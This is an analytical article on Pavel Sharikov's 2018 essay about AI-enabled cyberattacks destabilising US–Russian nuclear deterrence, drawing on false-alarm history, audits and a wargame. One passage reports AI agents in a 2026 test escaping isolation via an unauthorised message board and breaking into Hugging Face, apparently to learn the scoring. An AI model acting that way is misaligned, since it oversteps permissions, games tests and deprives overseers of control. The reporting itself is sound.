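# Pavel Sharikov's 2018 essay on artificial intelligence, cyberattack and nuclear weapons

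## The author, the publication and the nuclear background

*Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons* is an essay by Pavel Sharikov, a Russian scholar of American politics and cybersecurity policy. It appeared in late 2018 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (volume 74, issue 6, pages 368–373). Sharikov argued that armed forces could use artificial intelligence (AI), by which he mostly meant machine learning, in cyberattacks, and that this could upset the nuclear balance between the United States and Russia. He used "cyberattack" to mean an attempt to damage or destroy an opponent's computer network. He worried most about attacks on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, computers and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. He thought false signals in that system could provoke one of the two countries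 into a nuclear launch.

### Sharikov's career

Sharikov studied information policy before he turned to nuclear weapons. He defended a dissertation on American cybersecurity policy in Moscow in 2009, he recalled in *Q & A with visiting cyber scholar Pasha Sharikov*, an interview with CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where he spent the academic year 2019–2020. His book *Information security in a multipolar world* came out in 2015, according to the EastWest Institute's biographical note, *Pavel Sharikov*. When he wrote the essay, he was a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for US and Canadian Studies. He stayed there until 2021 and is now a leading researcher at the academy's Institute of Europe.

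His views differ from his government's. In *Understanding the Russian Approach to Information Security*, a commentary published by the European Leadership Network in January 2018, he attributed part of the West's distrust of Russia to the Russian political system's failure to adapt to the information age. He also found it "hardly imaginable" that the Russian government had orchestrated all the election interference that Western countries alleged. American intelligence agencies had concluded a year earlier that Vladimir Putin ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. A similar doubt about who is behind an attack recurs throughout his 2018 essay on artificial intelligence.

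### The 2016 article with Greg Austin

Sharikov and the Australian security scholar Greg Austin had already written about cyberattacks on nuclear forces. Their article, *Pre-emption is victory*, is dated November 2016 but went online only in August 2017. Austin and Sharikov (2016) began by noting that leading American military figures had discussed using cyberattacks to disable an enemy's nuclear missiles before launch. Russia did not seem to have as developed a concept of its own, but it now saw American plans to disrupt its nuclear command and control as the main threat it faced at the strategic level of war.

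Austin and Sharikov linked this to pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. A government that expects its launch system to fail in the first minutes of a war has a reason to use it before the war starts. This incentive is stronger if cyberspace favours the attacker, as many Western strategists believe. Austin and Sharikov saw the Russian interest in pre-emption and the Western view of cyberspace converging, and called the result "aggravated nuclear instability".

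*Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack* (Velez-Green, 2018) described a long debate over pre-emption among Russian military and civilian leaders. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), advocates of pre-emption believed that new weapons, including cyber weapons, gave a growing advantage to whichever side escalated first and might put Russia's nuclear forces at unprecedented risk. The Kremlin had apparently rejected their view so far, since CNAS (2018) noted that pre-emption was absent from Russia's published military doctrines. The other half of the claim, the Russian fear, has more support. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes Russia as acutely worried about cyber interference with its nuclear systems, but it also quotes Austin, so it may not be independent evidence.

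The 2018 essay adds AI to this picture. Sharikov writes that machine learning opens more targets to hackers and helps them find the weakest ones and choose the most damaging moment to attack. He built the essay around a four-part breakdown of the threat and left out the American plans and most of the argument about pre-emption. The danger he described in 2016 began with a deliberate act by one nuclear power against the other. Two years later he wrote that neither Russia nor the United States would logically want to provoke a nuclear launch with false data, but that a third party might. The two positions are compatible, since a state may well want to disable its rival's missiles but has every reason not to set them off. However, a reader who knows only the later essay would miss the more ordinary danger of a deliberate American or Russian operation against the other's command system. Sharikov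 did not explain why he had moved away from it.

### The Bulletin issue

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. The magazine is best known for its Doomsday Clock, a yearly judgement of how close humanity is to catastrophe. In January 2019, a few weeks after Sharikov's essay came out, the *Bulletin* left the Clock at two minutes to midnight in *A new abnormal* (2019).

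The theme of the issue was how fast-changing technologies combine to produce new kinds of global threat. In his introduction, the editor, John Mecklin, asked whether rising seas and drought would destabilise countries with nuclear arsenals, whether gene editing and brain implants would produce enhanced soldiers, and whether AI and cyberweapons together would upset a balance between the nuclear powers that had "held since the end of World War II". (The dating is loose, since the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949.) Sharikov's essay takes up the third question. Mecklin told readers that all these possibilities were expert assessments that governments needed to address, not science fiction.

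The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had already published an article in April 2018 about the risk that AI might become good enough at tracking missiles and submarines to make a country doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. In Sharikov's scenario, AI instead corrupts the computers that control the weapons. In both cases, a government stops trusting its ability to retaliate, and the nuclear balance depends on that trust.

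### How the nuclear balance works

Mutually assured destruction means that each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by striking first. Suppose, for example, that Russia has 1,000 warheads and a surprise American attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still wreck every large American city, so an American president has nothing to gain by attacking. The same is true for a Russian president considering an attack on the United States.

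But a surviving warhead deters nobody unless a leader can order its launch and the order gets through. If the attacker can also cut the communications to those hundred warheads, none of them is a deterrent. This is why Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, insisted that a nuclear weapon alone does not deter, because it needs a network that links warheads, missiles and satellites to political leaders and commanders. That network is becoming more digital. Specialists often sum up the demands on it as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always fire on a proper order and never without one. The two demands can conflict, since every extra lock against unauthorised use can also fail when a real order comes.

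Early warning is the other half of the machinery: the satellites, radars and computers that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. The time it leaves them is short. For a land-based missile flying between Russia and the United States, the round figures in common use give roughly this sequence:

- Minute 0: the missiles leave their silos.
- Minutes 1–2: satellites pick up the heat of the engines.
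- Minutes 3–10: duty officers judge whether the alarm is real and get the head of state on the line.
- Minutes 10–15: ground radars see the warheads and provide a second, independent check.
- Minutes 20–25: the last moment for an order, if the defender's own land-based missiles are to escape.
- Minute 30: the warheads land.

On these figures, a leader has about ten minutes to decide, and some of that time may pass before the radar data arrive. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can reach its target in ten or fifteen minutes, which leaves hardly any time to decide.

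A leader does not have to decide within that window. A country with missile submarines safely at sea can absorb an attack and retaliate later, provided its orders still reach the submarines. Launching on warning is a policy choice, and critics want to change it. Ramana and Kurando (2019), also writing in the *Bulletin*, argued that quick-launch policies make cyberattacks on Russia's command system more dangerous and that both countries should abandon those policies. An essay for Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, recommended launch procedures that leave enough time to process information.

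If a leader suspects that an intruder is inside the command system, waiting looks dangerous because the order to retaliate may not get through later. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, called this the pressure to "use-'em-before-you-lose-'em", and pointed out that the fear of a cyberattack can create it whether or not the attack would have worked. Spying can also create it, since the victim may mistake spying for sabotage. More generally, according to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, nuclear rivals who lose certainty about their ability to retaliate face stronger incentives to strike first. That is the opposite of strategic stability, which *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines as a state in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

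Doubt about early warning has less predictable effects. Sharikov feared that a forged alarm could persuade a leader that missiles are on their way. A blank screen during a crisis might be just as alarming if the leader thinks the enemy has blinded the satellites to hide an attack. But a leader who knows that hackers can forge an alarm also has good reason to disbelieve one and wait for radar confirmation. Sharikov does not consider this possibility in his essay. The effect probably depends on how tense things already are and whether the leader can check with the other side.

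### Relations in 2018 and the two meanings of security

Sharikov wrote that many of the traditional contacts between the United States and Russia, including military ones, had ended, and he counted this as another factor upsetting mutually assured destruction. He thought a confrontation like the Cold War was returning, but that new technologies made it less predictable. Inspectors from each country were still visiting the other's nuclear bases under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, but his point was about regular dialogue, which a few inspections could not replace.

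Any talks about cyberattack would also have faced an older problem of vocabulary. American officials speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of hardware, software and data, while Russian officials speak of information security, which also covers the content of information. Sharikov gave the example of fake news, which falls under Russian security policy even when it spreads over an intact network and so breaches nothing in the American sense. He wrote that the Russian approach aimed to ensure that citizens saw only content the government considered "proper".

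He had been explaining this difference for years. In *Cybersecurity in Russian-U.S. Relations*, Sharikov (2013) pointed out that Russia's official information security doctrine of 2000 did not contain the word "internet" but dealt with spiritual development and moral stability. He also connected the Russian idea with the philosopher Vladimir Vernadsky, who wrote of a sphere of human knowledge surrounding the Earth. In the 2018 commentary for the European Leadership Network, he wrote more bluntly that the Russian government understood sovereignty as the "nonproliferation" of foreign information among its citizens.

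Russia and the United States disagree about what an agreement on cyberattacks should cover. Russia has pressed for United Nations rules since the late 1990s, and its draft convention lists psychological campaigns against another state's population among the main threats. A government that signed it would be accepting that hostile broadcasting belongs in the same class as sabotage of a power grid. The United States will not accept that, because it would give censorship a basis in international law. The dispute over content therefore also blocks agreement on sabotage, where the two governments might otherwise agree. Russia has its own suspicions. When Hillary Clinton said in 2010 that an attack on one nation's networks could be an attack on all, Sharikov thought the statement resembled NATO's mutual defence clause. In 2012 Russia blocked a European proposal for countries to warn one another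 of cyberattacks, reportedly because its officials thought the transparency measures threatened national sovereignty.

Sharikov described another obstacle in his half of *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace*, a joint American-Russian paper (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021). Russia's official position is that armed forces should not use cyber tools at all and that Russia does not use them offensively, while the United States treats them as a legitimate part of a military arsenal. Denying that it has such weapons leaves Russia poorly placed to negotiate limits on their targets. Sharikov wanted Moscow to drop this position, which he thought failed to separate existential dangers from lesser disputes.

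The two vocabularies differ less sharply than the 2018 essay suggests. After 2016 many Americans began to see foreign disinformation as a security problem too, and Zabierek and colleagues listed it among the things both governments found highly problematic. The difference also hardly matters for the essay's main subject. Sharikov uses the narrow technical definition of a cyberattack, damage to an opponent's network, and an intruder in a launch computer is a threat under either government's definition. Nuclear command and control is therefore one of the few subjects on which the two sides could negotiate without first agreeing on definitions, if they could keep it separate from other issues.

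## What the essay argues and what its sources support

Sharikov breaks the threat into four elements: the source of an attack, the means, the target and the defence. He suggests that strategists can study each one separately, but his answers are not always consistent. He names the three leading military powers as the most likely attackers when he discusses sources, but his example of the attacker to fear is Al Qaeda when he discusses targets.

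### The source of an attack

Sharikov expects attacks to come from the United States, China, Russia or their close allies, because he says only those three countries are developing serious military AI. He also says that a strong commercial AI industry does not necessarily give a country offensive weapons. He offers some evidence on each of the three countries, but almost none of it concerns cyberattack.

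For the United States, Sharikov cites a count of 592 Pentagon projects involving some form of AI. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave that number to a congressional committee, saying "I was told that we have 592", according to MeriTalk. C4ISRNET's *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* reported that Griffin doubted all of them belonged in a central AI office. The count shows how widely the Pentagon was using AI, but not how much of the work involved hacking. Sharikov also quotes an objective from the 2018 National Defense Strategy as clear proof that AI was a top priority, but the quoted sentence is about a "National Security Innovation Base" and does not mention AI.

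On China, Sharikov quotes Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces, who thought that military AI "could enable a disruptive operational advantage". The quotation is accurate, but *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017) is largely about drones and lists cyber warfare as one of many possible uses of AI. Sharikov concludes that China is taking a relatively low-tech approach, such as using swarms of drones to offset the advantages of richer rivals. Kania did describe swarms as a way to attack American aircraft carriers, but she also called Chinese AI "cutting edge" and thought China might overtake the United States. Sharikov therefore understates the capability of China, one of his three suspects.

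Sharikov's evidence on Russia is a military encyclopaedia entry that lists three research priorities, and he admits that he cannot tell what they mean in practice. The full entry, which he translates in an endnote, is more relevant than he allows because it describes AI in the Strategic Missile Forces, including a system that supports official decisions. These forces operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, and nothing else in the essay places AI so close to nuclear command, yet Sharikov does not discuss it. However, the entry is undated, and much of it concerns expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists and are an older technology than the machine learning he is worried about.

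Sharikov's main concern about military AI is its role in decisions. He writes that in a fast-moving crisis, AI may make a choice that escalates the conflict. He cites no source for this and does not say whether the AI would act by itself or advise a person. Advice is the more likely danger. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) summarises a paper by RAND researchers, who thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks.

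One way this could happen is through automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output instead of checking it. Johnson points out in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that keeping a person in charge does not cure it, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a machine. In 2003 American Patriot air defence crews fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq, and army investigators found that automation bias had contributed. Nuclear-armed states broadly agree that they should not hand launch decisions to machines, but an officer who formally makes the decision can still do whatever the software recommends.

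### The means of attack

Sharikov takes his list of military uses of AI from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018): intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons. He says that nearly all of these could increase the scale and speed of a cyberattack. This is plausible for intelligence work, but it is hard to see how better logistics or autonomous vehicles would help a hacker.

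Sharikov himself adds two technologies. One is a software agent that stores what it learns during reconnaissance and uses it to plan its way into a network. The other is a swarm of cooperating agents, which would be harder to stop because it has no central controller for defenders to find and shut down. He also cites a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a sign that software could replace human hackers. Programs in such a contest repair their own flaws while looking for flaws in their opponents.

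Sharikov argues that keeping weapons under human control does not remove the danger, because an adversary could still hack and misuse them. He is replying to diplomats who, in United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons, had broadly agreed that people should remain the key decision makers on the battlefield.

Sharikov's historical precedent is the Dead Hand, officially called Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for launching missiles if a nuclear attack killed the leadership in Moscow. He relies on the journalist David Hoffman's tribute to Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who perfected the system. West Hawaii Today (2012) also carried the tribute. Sharikov places the Dead Hand in a bunker in the Ural Mountains, but he may have merged two projects. In Hoffman's account, the Urals site was a command post where Yarynich tested a radio link the year before he was assigned to Perimeter.

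The Dead Hand is a weak precedent for an AI attack. The Soviet Union built it to retaliate, and a few duty officers in buried bunkers would have made the final decision. According to a *Wired* article that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, Yarynich even thought the system made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful alarm.

Sharikov writes about the system in the past tense, but it outlived the Soviet Union. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* described it in 2009 as still in place on a lower level of alert, and Johnson notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. Its survival makes it more relevant as a possible target. Any system that acts after the leadership has died needs a way to detect those deaths, and false data could distort the result. Sharikov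 does not connect the system to this risk.

### The targets and the chain to nuclear war

Sharikov begins with civilian infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals, air traffic systems and power stations. Private companies own most of it, so governments cannot easily guarantee its security.

Nuclear command and control worries Sharikov more. Hoffman's piece in West Hawaii Today supports this ranking well, although Sharikov uses it only for the Dead Hand. Hoffman writes that Yarynich later worked on computer models for the Soviet general staff and concluded that the command system was both more important and more vulnerable than the rockets and warheads.

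The route from a cyberattack to a nuclear launch takes up only a few sentences of the essay. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. An intruder enters the command system, or deceives its computers with false signals.
2. The system gives leaders or commanders false data.
3. They conclude that an attack has begun, or that they will soon be unable to retaliate.
4. One government launches nuclear weapons, although neither side wanted a war.

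Sharikov does not state the third step explicitly, writing only that such interference undermines mutually assured destruction. He also mentions command and control but never early warning, the system a false report of incoming missiles would come from. He may have meant to include it, since some specialists, including Johnson, treat early warning as part of the command system.

On the first step, Sharikov concedes there was no evidence that cyberweapons could attack nuclear military facilities. He says only that nobody should exclude the possibility.

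The second step has some support from Martin Libicki, the RAND analyst whom Sharikov cites on deterrence. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, Libicki (2009) accepted that hackers can plant false information that misleads both people and machines, but he explained why this is difficult. If one program records what enters and leaves a warehouse while another counts the stock, an intruder who alters only one of them creates a contradiction that reveals the attack. Early warning has the same protection when satellites and radars check each other, because a forger would have to corrupt both in matching ways.

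Libicki's work is also relevant to the last two steps. He observed that a successful attack makes people distrust even systems the attacker never touched, which fits Sharikov's fear of lost confidence. However, he stressed that attackers can seldom predict how a system and its operators will respond. Breaking a warning computer is much easier than making a president believe a particular falsehood and act on it. Sharikov offers no evidence that a leader would respond to false data by launching.

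### The third-party attack

Sharikov fears that a third party, which could be another state or a non-state group such as Al Qaeda, might provoke a launch. He does not show that Al Qaeda had the skills or the intention to do this. Libicki noted in 2009 that the group had carried out no known cyberattacks on the United States, although it had been fighting the country since at least 1998 and had no reason to hold back.

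A convincing false alarm would probably take a state's resources, though skill with computers may not be the main obstacle for others. Libicki thought that an individual could discover any software flaw that a state could. But outsiders are much less likely to know how a particular military system works and fails, because that knowledge is often secret. States are also better at recruiting insiders and at tampering with equipment before its owner installs it. The groups that might want a nuclear war are therefore the least able to cause one. A state with the necessary resources would have little reason to want a nuclear war, because it would almost certainly be harmed too.

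Sharikov emphasizes the difficulty of attribution, calling it almost impossible. Libicki was slightly less pessimistic. He called it "often guesswork" but listed clues that can distinguish state hackers from freelancers, such as methodical work and a large stock of unfamiliar techniques.

The difficulty of tracing a cyberattack matters less to a forged missile alarm than Sharikov implies, because a victim fooled by the forgery does not know there was an attack to trace. Tracing becomes important when the victim discovers an intruder in its command system, blames its nuclear rival and concludes that a first strike is coming. This is much easier to cause, because the attacker does not have to forge matching data and being discovered may be enough. A third country that was only spying could even cause it by accident. Sharikov does not separate this danger from the forged alarm, although this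 one is more plausible.

American policy adds to the risk. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, connects the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review to the question of whether a state might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In the review, published months before Sharikov's essay, the Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, including after non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command or warning systems. A wrongly attributed cyberattack could therefore lead to a deliberate nuclear response. Libicki warned that the more seriously a country threatens to retaliate, the more its rival's enemies can gain by framing that rival for an attack.

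A third party might not need to enter a military network. Johnson describes how non-state groups could use AI-made fake news and videos to make a government exaggerate a threat. This would be far easier for a terrorist group. Sharikov's essay doesn't cover this tactic because he defines a cyberattack as damage to a network, though it would fit within the Russian idea of information security that he explains at the start.

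### Defence and deterrence

Sharikov wants defences that learn too, since the methods of attack keep changing, but he says little about what they would look like. Libicki was more hopeful about defence, because an intruder can enter only through an opening the system provides, and the system's owners can often close that opening. That ought to help a nuclear command network, which needs fewer outside connections than a bank.

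Sharikov thinks elements of deterrence might still be useful, but that deterring cyberattacks by threat is "nearly unfeasible". He gives two reasons. First, rivals can count warheads and launchers but have almost no way to compare AI capabilities, so they cannot reach parity. Second, a threat must be credible, which means someone has to test or use the weapon, and once an enemy has seen a cyberweapon, it can develop a remedy.

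The argument about parity is weak. Nuclear deterrence requires only enough surviving warheads to retaliate, which is why China's far smaller arsenal could deter the United States in 2018. Counting matters mainly to negotiators setting limits. Sharikov cites Libicki in support of his conclusion, but counting is not among the nine differences Libicki listed between cyber and nuclear deterrence.

The second reason is much closer to Libicki. A cyberattack exploits a flaw, and a victim who recognises the attack will try to repair that flaw, so the same attack may not work twice. The thousandth nuclear bomb, by contrast, can be as powerful as the first. Still, a government that demonstrates its skill with one cyberattack reveals only one method, and may persuade others that it has more in reserve.

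Sharikov leaves attribution out of this part of the essay, although it would have been his best argument. If a victim can trace only one attack in ten, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the attacker's gain from a successful attack, or the attacker would still gain on average. Other countries would see a penalty that large as disproportionate, as Libicki observed, and punishing the wrong country would create a new enemy.

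Even so, Libicki wrote that cyber deterrence "may well work", while giving many reasons for caution; he did not conclude that it was nearly unfeasible. He was also discussing only the use of cyberattacks to retaliate for cyberattacks. Governments can threaten sanctions or military force as well. Russian and American nuclear weapons would themselves be a powerful deterrent to a state considering an attack on either country's nuclear command, if the victim could identify the attacker. Sharikov's pessimism is better founded for a group like Al Qaeda, which has few computer systems worth attacking and might hope to stay hidden.

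### What AI adds

Much of this argument does not depend on AI. Long before machine learning, intruders could plant false data and hide their identity, and their tools stopped working once the flaws they exploited were fixed. Libicki described all three problems in 2009. Sharikov writes that machine learning has made banks, hospitals and power stations vulnerable to hackers, but they are vulnerable because of flawed software and network connections, and AI makes the flaws easier to find and exploit.

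Software that searches for flaws automatically is still a large change, because it lets a small group attempt what once took a large staff and lets a state attack many more targets at once. If an agent can explore an unfamiliar network and learn as it goes, it might also weaken the best protection against terrorists, which is their ignorance of how military systems work. Sharikov's agent with a memory suggests this possibility, though he does not apply the idea to his Al Qaeda example.

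AI inside the command system creates a different weakness. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, noted that an adversary who controls some of an AI system's inputs can fool it surprisingly easily, for example by changing how a vehicle is painted before someone photographs it. If a military used AI to interpret warning data, an attacker might deceive the system without breaking into it, and officers with a strong automation bias might then accept the result. Sharikov worries about both AI in crisis decisions and signals that deceive computers, but he discusses them in different parts of the essay and never connects them. Together, these two concerns make a stronger case that AI raises the nuclear danger than his list of hacking tools does.

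### Errors of fact and quotation

The essay contains several small errors. Sharikov calls the physicist Erwin Schrödinger Danish, but he was Austrian. He describes Henry Kissinger's 2018 article in *The Atlantic* as an interview, then correctly calls it an article. He says the 2003 American strategy for protecting infrastructure named 13 critical "objects", but it listed 11 critical sectors and five kinds of key asset. He describes Project Maven, which Google employees opposed, as an effort to develop a military drone. The Pentagon project actually used machine learning to analyse drone video, which is a better example of his claim that the AI arms race is about analysing information.

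Sharikov also misattributes two quotations. He quotes Yarynich as saying it was "utter stupidity" to keep the Dead Hand secret, but the wording is Hoffman's paraphrase of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today. He attributes a statement about AI transforming the Defense Department to Brendan McCord, though Ferdinando (2018) wrote those words in her report of McCord's speech. He also describes McCord as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, when McCord headed only the unit's machine learning work.

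None of these mistakes affects the argument, but Sharikov's use of Libicki does. Sharikov turns to negotiated rules partly because he holds that deterrence has almost no chance of working, which is a stronger claim than Libicki made.

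## Evidence from incidents, audits, false alarms and wargames

Sharikov's warning depends on three claims: AI makes cyberattacks more powerful, attackers can reach nuclear command and control systems, and an attack on those systems could lead a government to escalate. Evidence for the first claim has grown quickly since 2018. The other two are harder to test because governments keep their command systems secret and no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

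### AI and hacking

The DARPA contest that Sharikov cited was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems competed without human help to find and repair flaws in unfamiliar software. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against teams of human hackers and came last. DARPA had built a simplified operating system for the event, so the machines were not tested on software as complicated as a bank's or an army's. In 2018 the contest was good evidence that software could do some of a hacker's work, but not that it could replace skilled people.

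By late 2026 attackers were using AI on a large scale. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Sharikov was right that AI would increase the scale and speed of attacks. The British findings give less support to the idea that AI opens new ways into well-protected networks. The findings may not cover the most capable attackers, though, because a state that had entered a military network would try hard to avoid detection.

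Attackers are also aiming at the civilian targets that Sharikov listed first. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (Newsweek, December 2026) reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The warning does not show how often these attacks succeed.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI cooperated in a cyberattack, much like the swarm in Sharikov's essay. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the test was scored.

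Sharikov did not foresee an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which no person seems to have chosen as a target. Every attacker he considers is a government or a group with a political purpose. If agents broke into a military network without anyone choosing it as a target, the victim might well blame its nuclear rival. But Hugging Face is a commercial service on the open internet, so the break-in does not show that agents could get into a closed military network.

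### Whether attackers can reach nuclear command

The best public evidence about the security of American weapons comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* came out in October 2018, shortly before Sharikov's essay. The auditors read reports of Pentagon tests run between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development, and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. In nearly all the systems tested, the testers had found flaws serious enough to stop the weapon doing its job.

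Many of the break-ins were easy. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one programme, staff had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. Yet the officials GAO met believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

The operators' failure to notice the intruders may matter more for Sharikov's argument. One test team went undetected for several weeks. In another test, the alarm correctly identified the intruders, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When testers restarted a system, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Operators who mistake an attack for a fault will not start a war over it, but they will also leave the intruder in place, perhaps until a crisis.

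The audit cannot show whether nuclear command has the same weaknesses, because GAO kept the names of the systems secret and the programmes could still fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some of the figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. A Pentagon test official told the auditors that the speed of a break-in is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on one. But GAO thought the known flaws were probably a small part of the total, since the Pentagon had not tested every programme or imitated the most capable attackers. The audit therefore gives reason not to assume that a system is secure just because it is military.

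Lindsay explains why nuclear command would be much harder to attack. The attacker would need long reconnaissance, experts on that country's equipment, and rehearsals to convince commanders that the operation would work. It would also have to predict how officers would behave once their systems began to fail, and communicate undetected with its software inside the network. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and it targeted a fuel plant rather than a working nuclear force. Lindsay thinks non-state groups are unlikely to manage such an operation. He expects attempts to come mainly from other nuclear powers, which would want their own weapons as insurance in case the victim found out.

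Governments have shown interest in such operations. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing sought to disrupt Soviet command, and Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it through spies were badly frightened. Lindsay also cites press reports that the United States may have interfered with North Korean missiles. These examples are better evidence of what governments want to do than of what works. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) pointed out in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that researchers have no large collection of cases to study. Successful operations are also likely to be highly classified.

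Lindsay's argument and the auditors' findings are consistent because a test team only has to get in, while someone who wants to disable or deceive nuclear command must also remain hidden and produce a precise effect at the right moment. The difficulties Lindsay describes offer less protection against an intruder, perhaps only a spy, who causes a crisis by being discovered.

### The false alarm of November 1979

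Officers have already had to judge false data about a nuclear attack, although that data was produced by accident. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Early press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

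In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979), a military aide at the White House, forwarded the official explanation, a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that the display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. They began the procedures for a mass attack, and senior officers joined an emergency conference.

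The warning satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles. Officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces noticed the contradiction within a minute, because they received some data directly from the sensors rather than through NORAD's computer. By Brown's account, the conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way.

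Even so, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without Carter on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's memo is probably the better source on this point because it dates from the same month, but he was also defending a system for which he was responsible.

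Two more alarms followed in June 1980, and the Pentagon blamed a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. The chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably comes from one of these alarms. Odom woke him at 3 a.m. with news of an attack and later raised the number of missiles to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate and was about to phone Carter when Odom called again to say other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball puts it in June 1980. June fits better because, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the November alarm came shortly before 9 a.m.

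The events of 1979 suggest that deliberately faking an attack would be difficult. A realistic picture of an attack reached the main warning centre, but it was discounted within minutes because satellite and radar data did not match it. A forger would have had to corrupt that data too, including what went directly to other headquarters. Lindsay notes that there have been hundreds if not thousands of false alarms without any decision to launch.

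But an attacker, unlike an accident, can choose the moment. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests, and an attacker could wait for either. Brzezinski's reaction also shows that a senior official can believe a false report for several minutes, even when others already doubt it.

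Sharikov considers only whether the victim of false data would launch, but the victim's precautions might also mislead and frighten its rival. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might respond in kind and start a chain reaction. An official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

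### A wargame about hacking and nuclear weapons

Schneider and colleagues used a wargame to study how people respond when hackers can disable nuclear command. Between 2018 and 2020, they ran it with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

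The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group learned that they could probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the neighbour could do this to them. The third was told both things, and the fourth neither. If fear of losing control makes leaders strike first, the teams told only that they were vulnerable should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons.

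They were not. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with the cyberweapon did so:

| Team's position in the second scenario | Teams | Attacked the rival's nuclear command by cyber means | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 23 | just over 30% of this group and the next combined | 0% |
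| Neither | 24 | see above | 0% |

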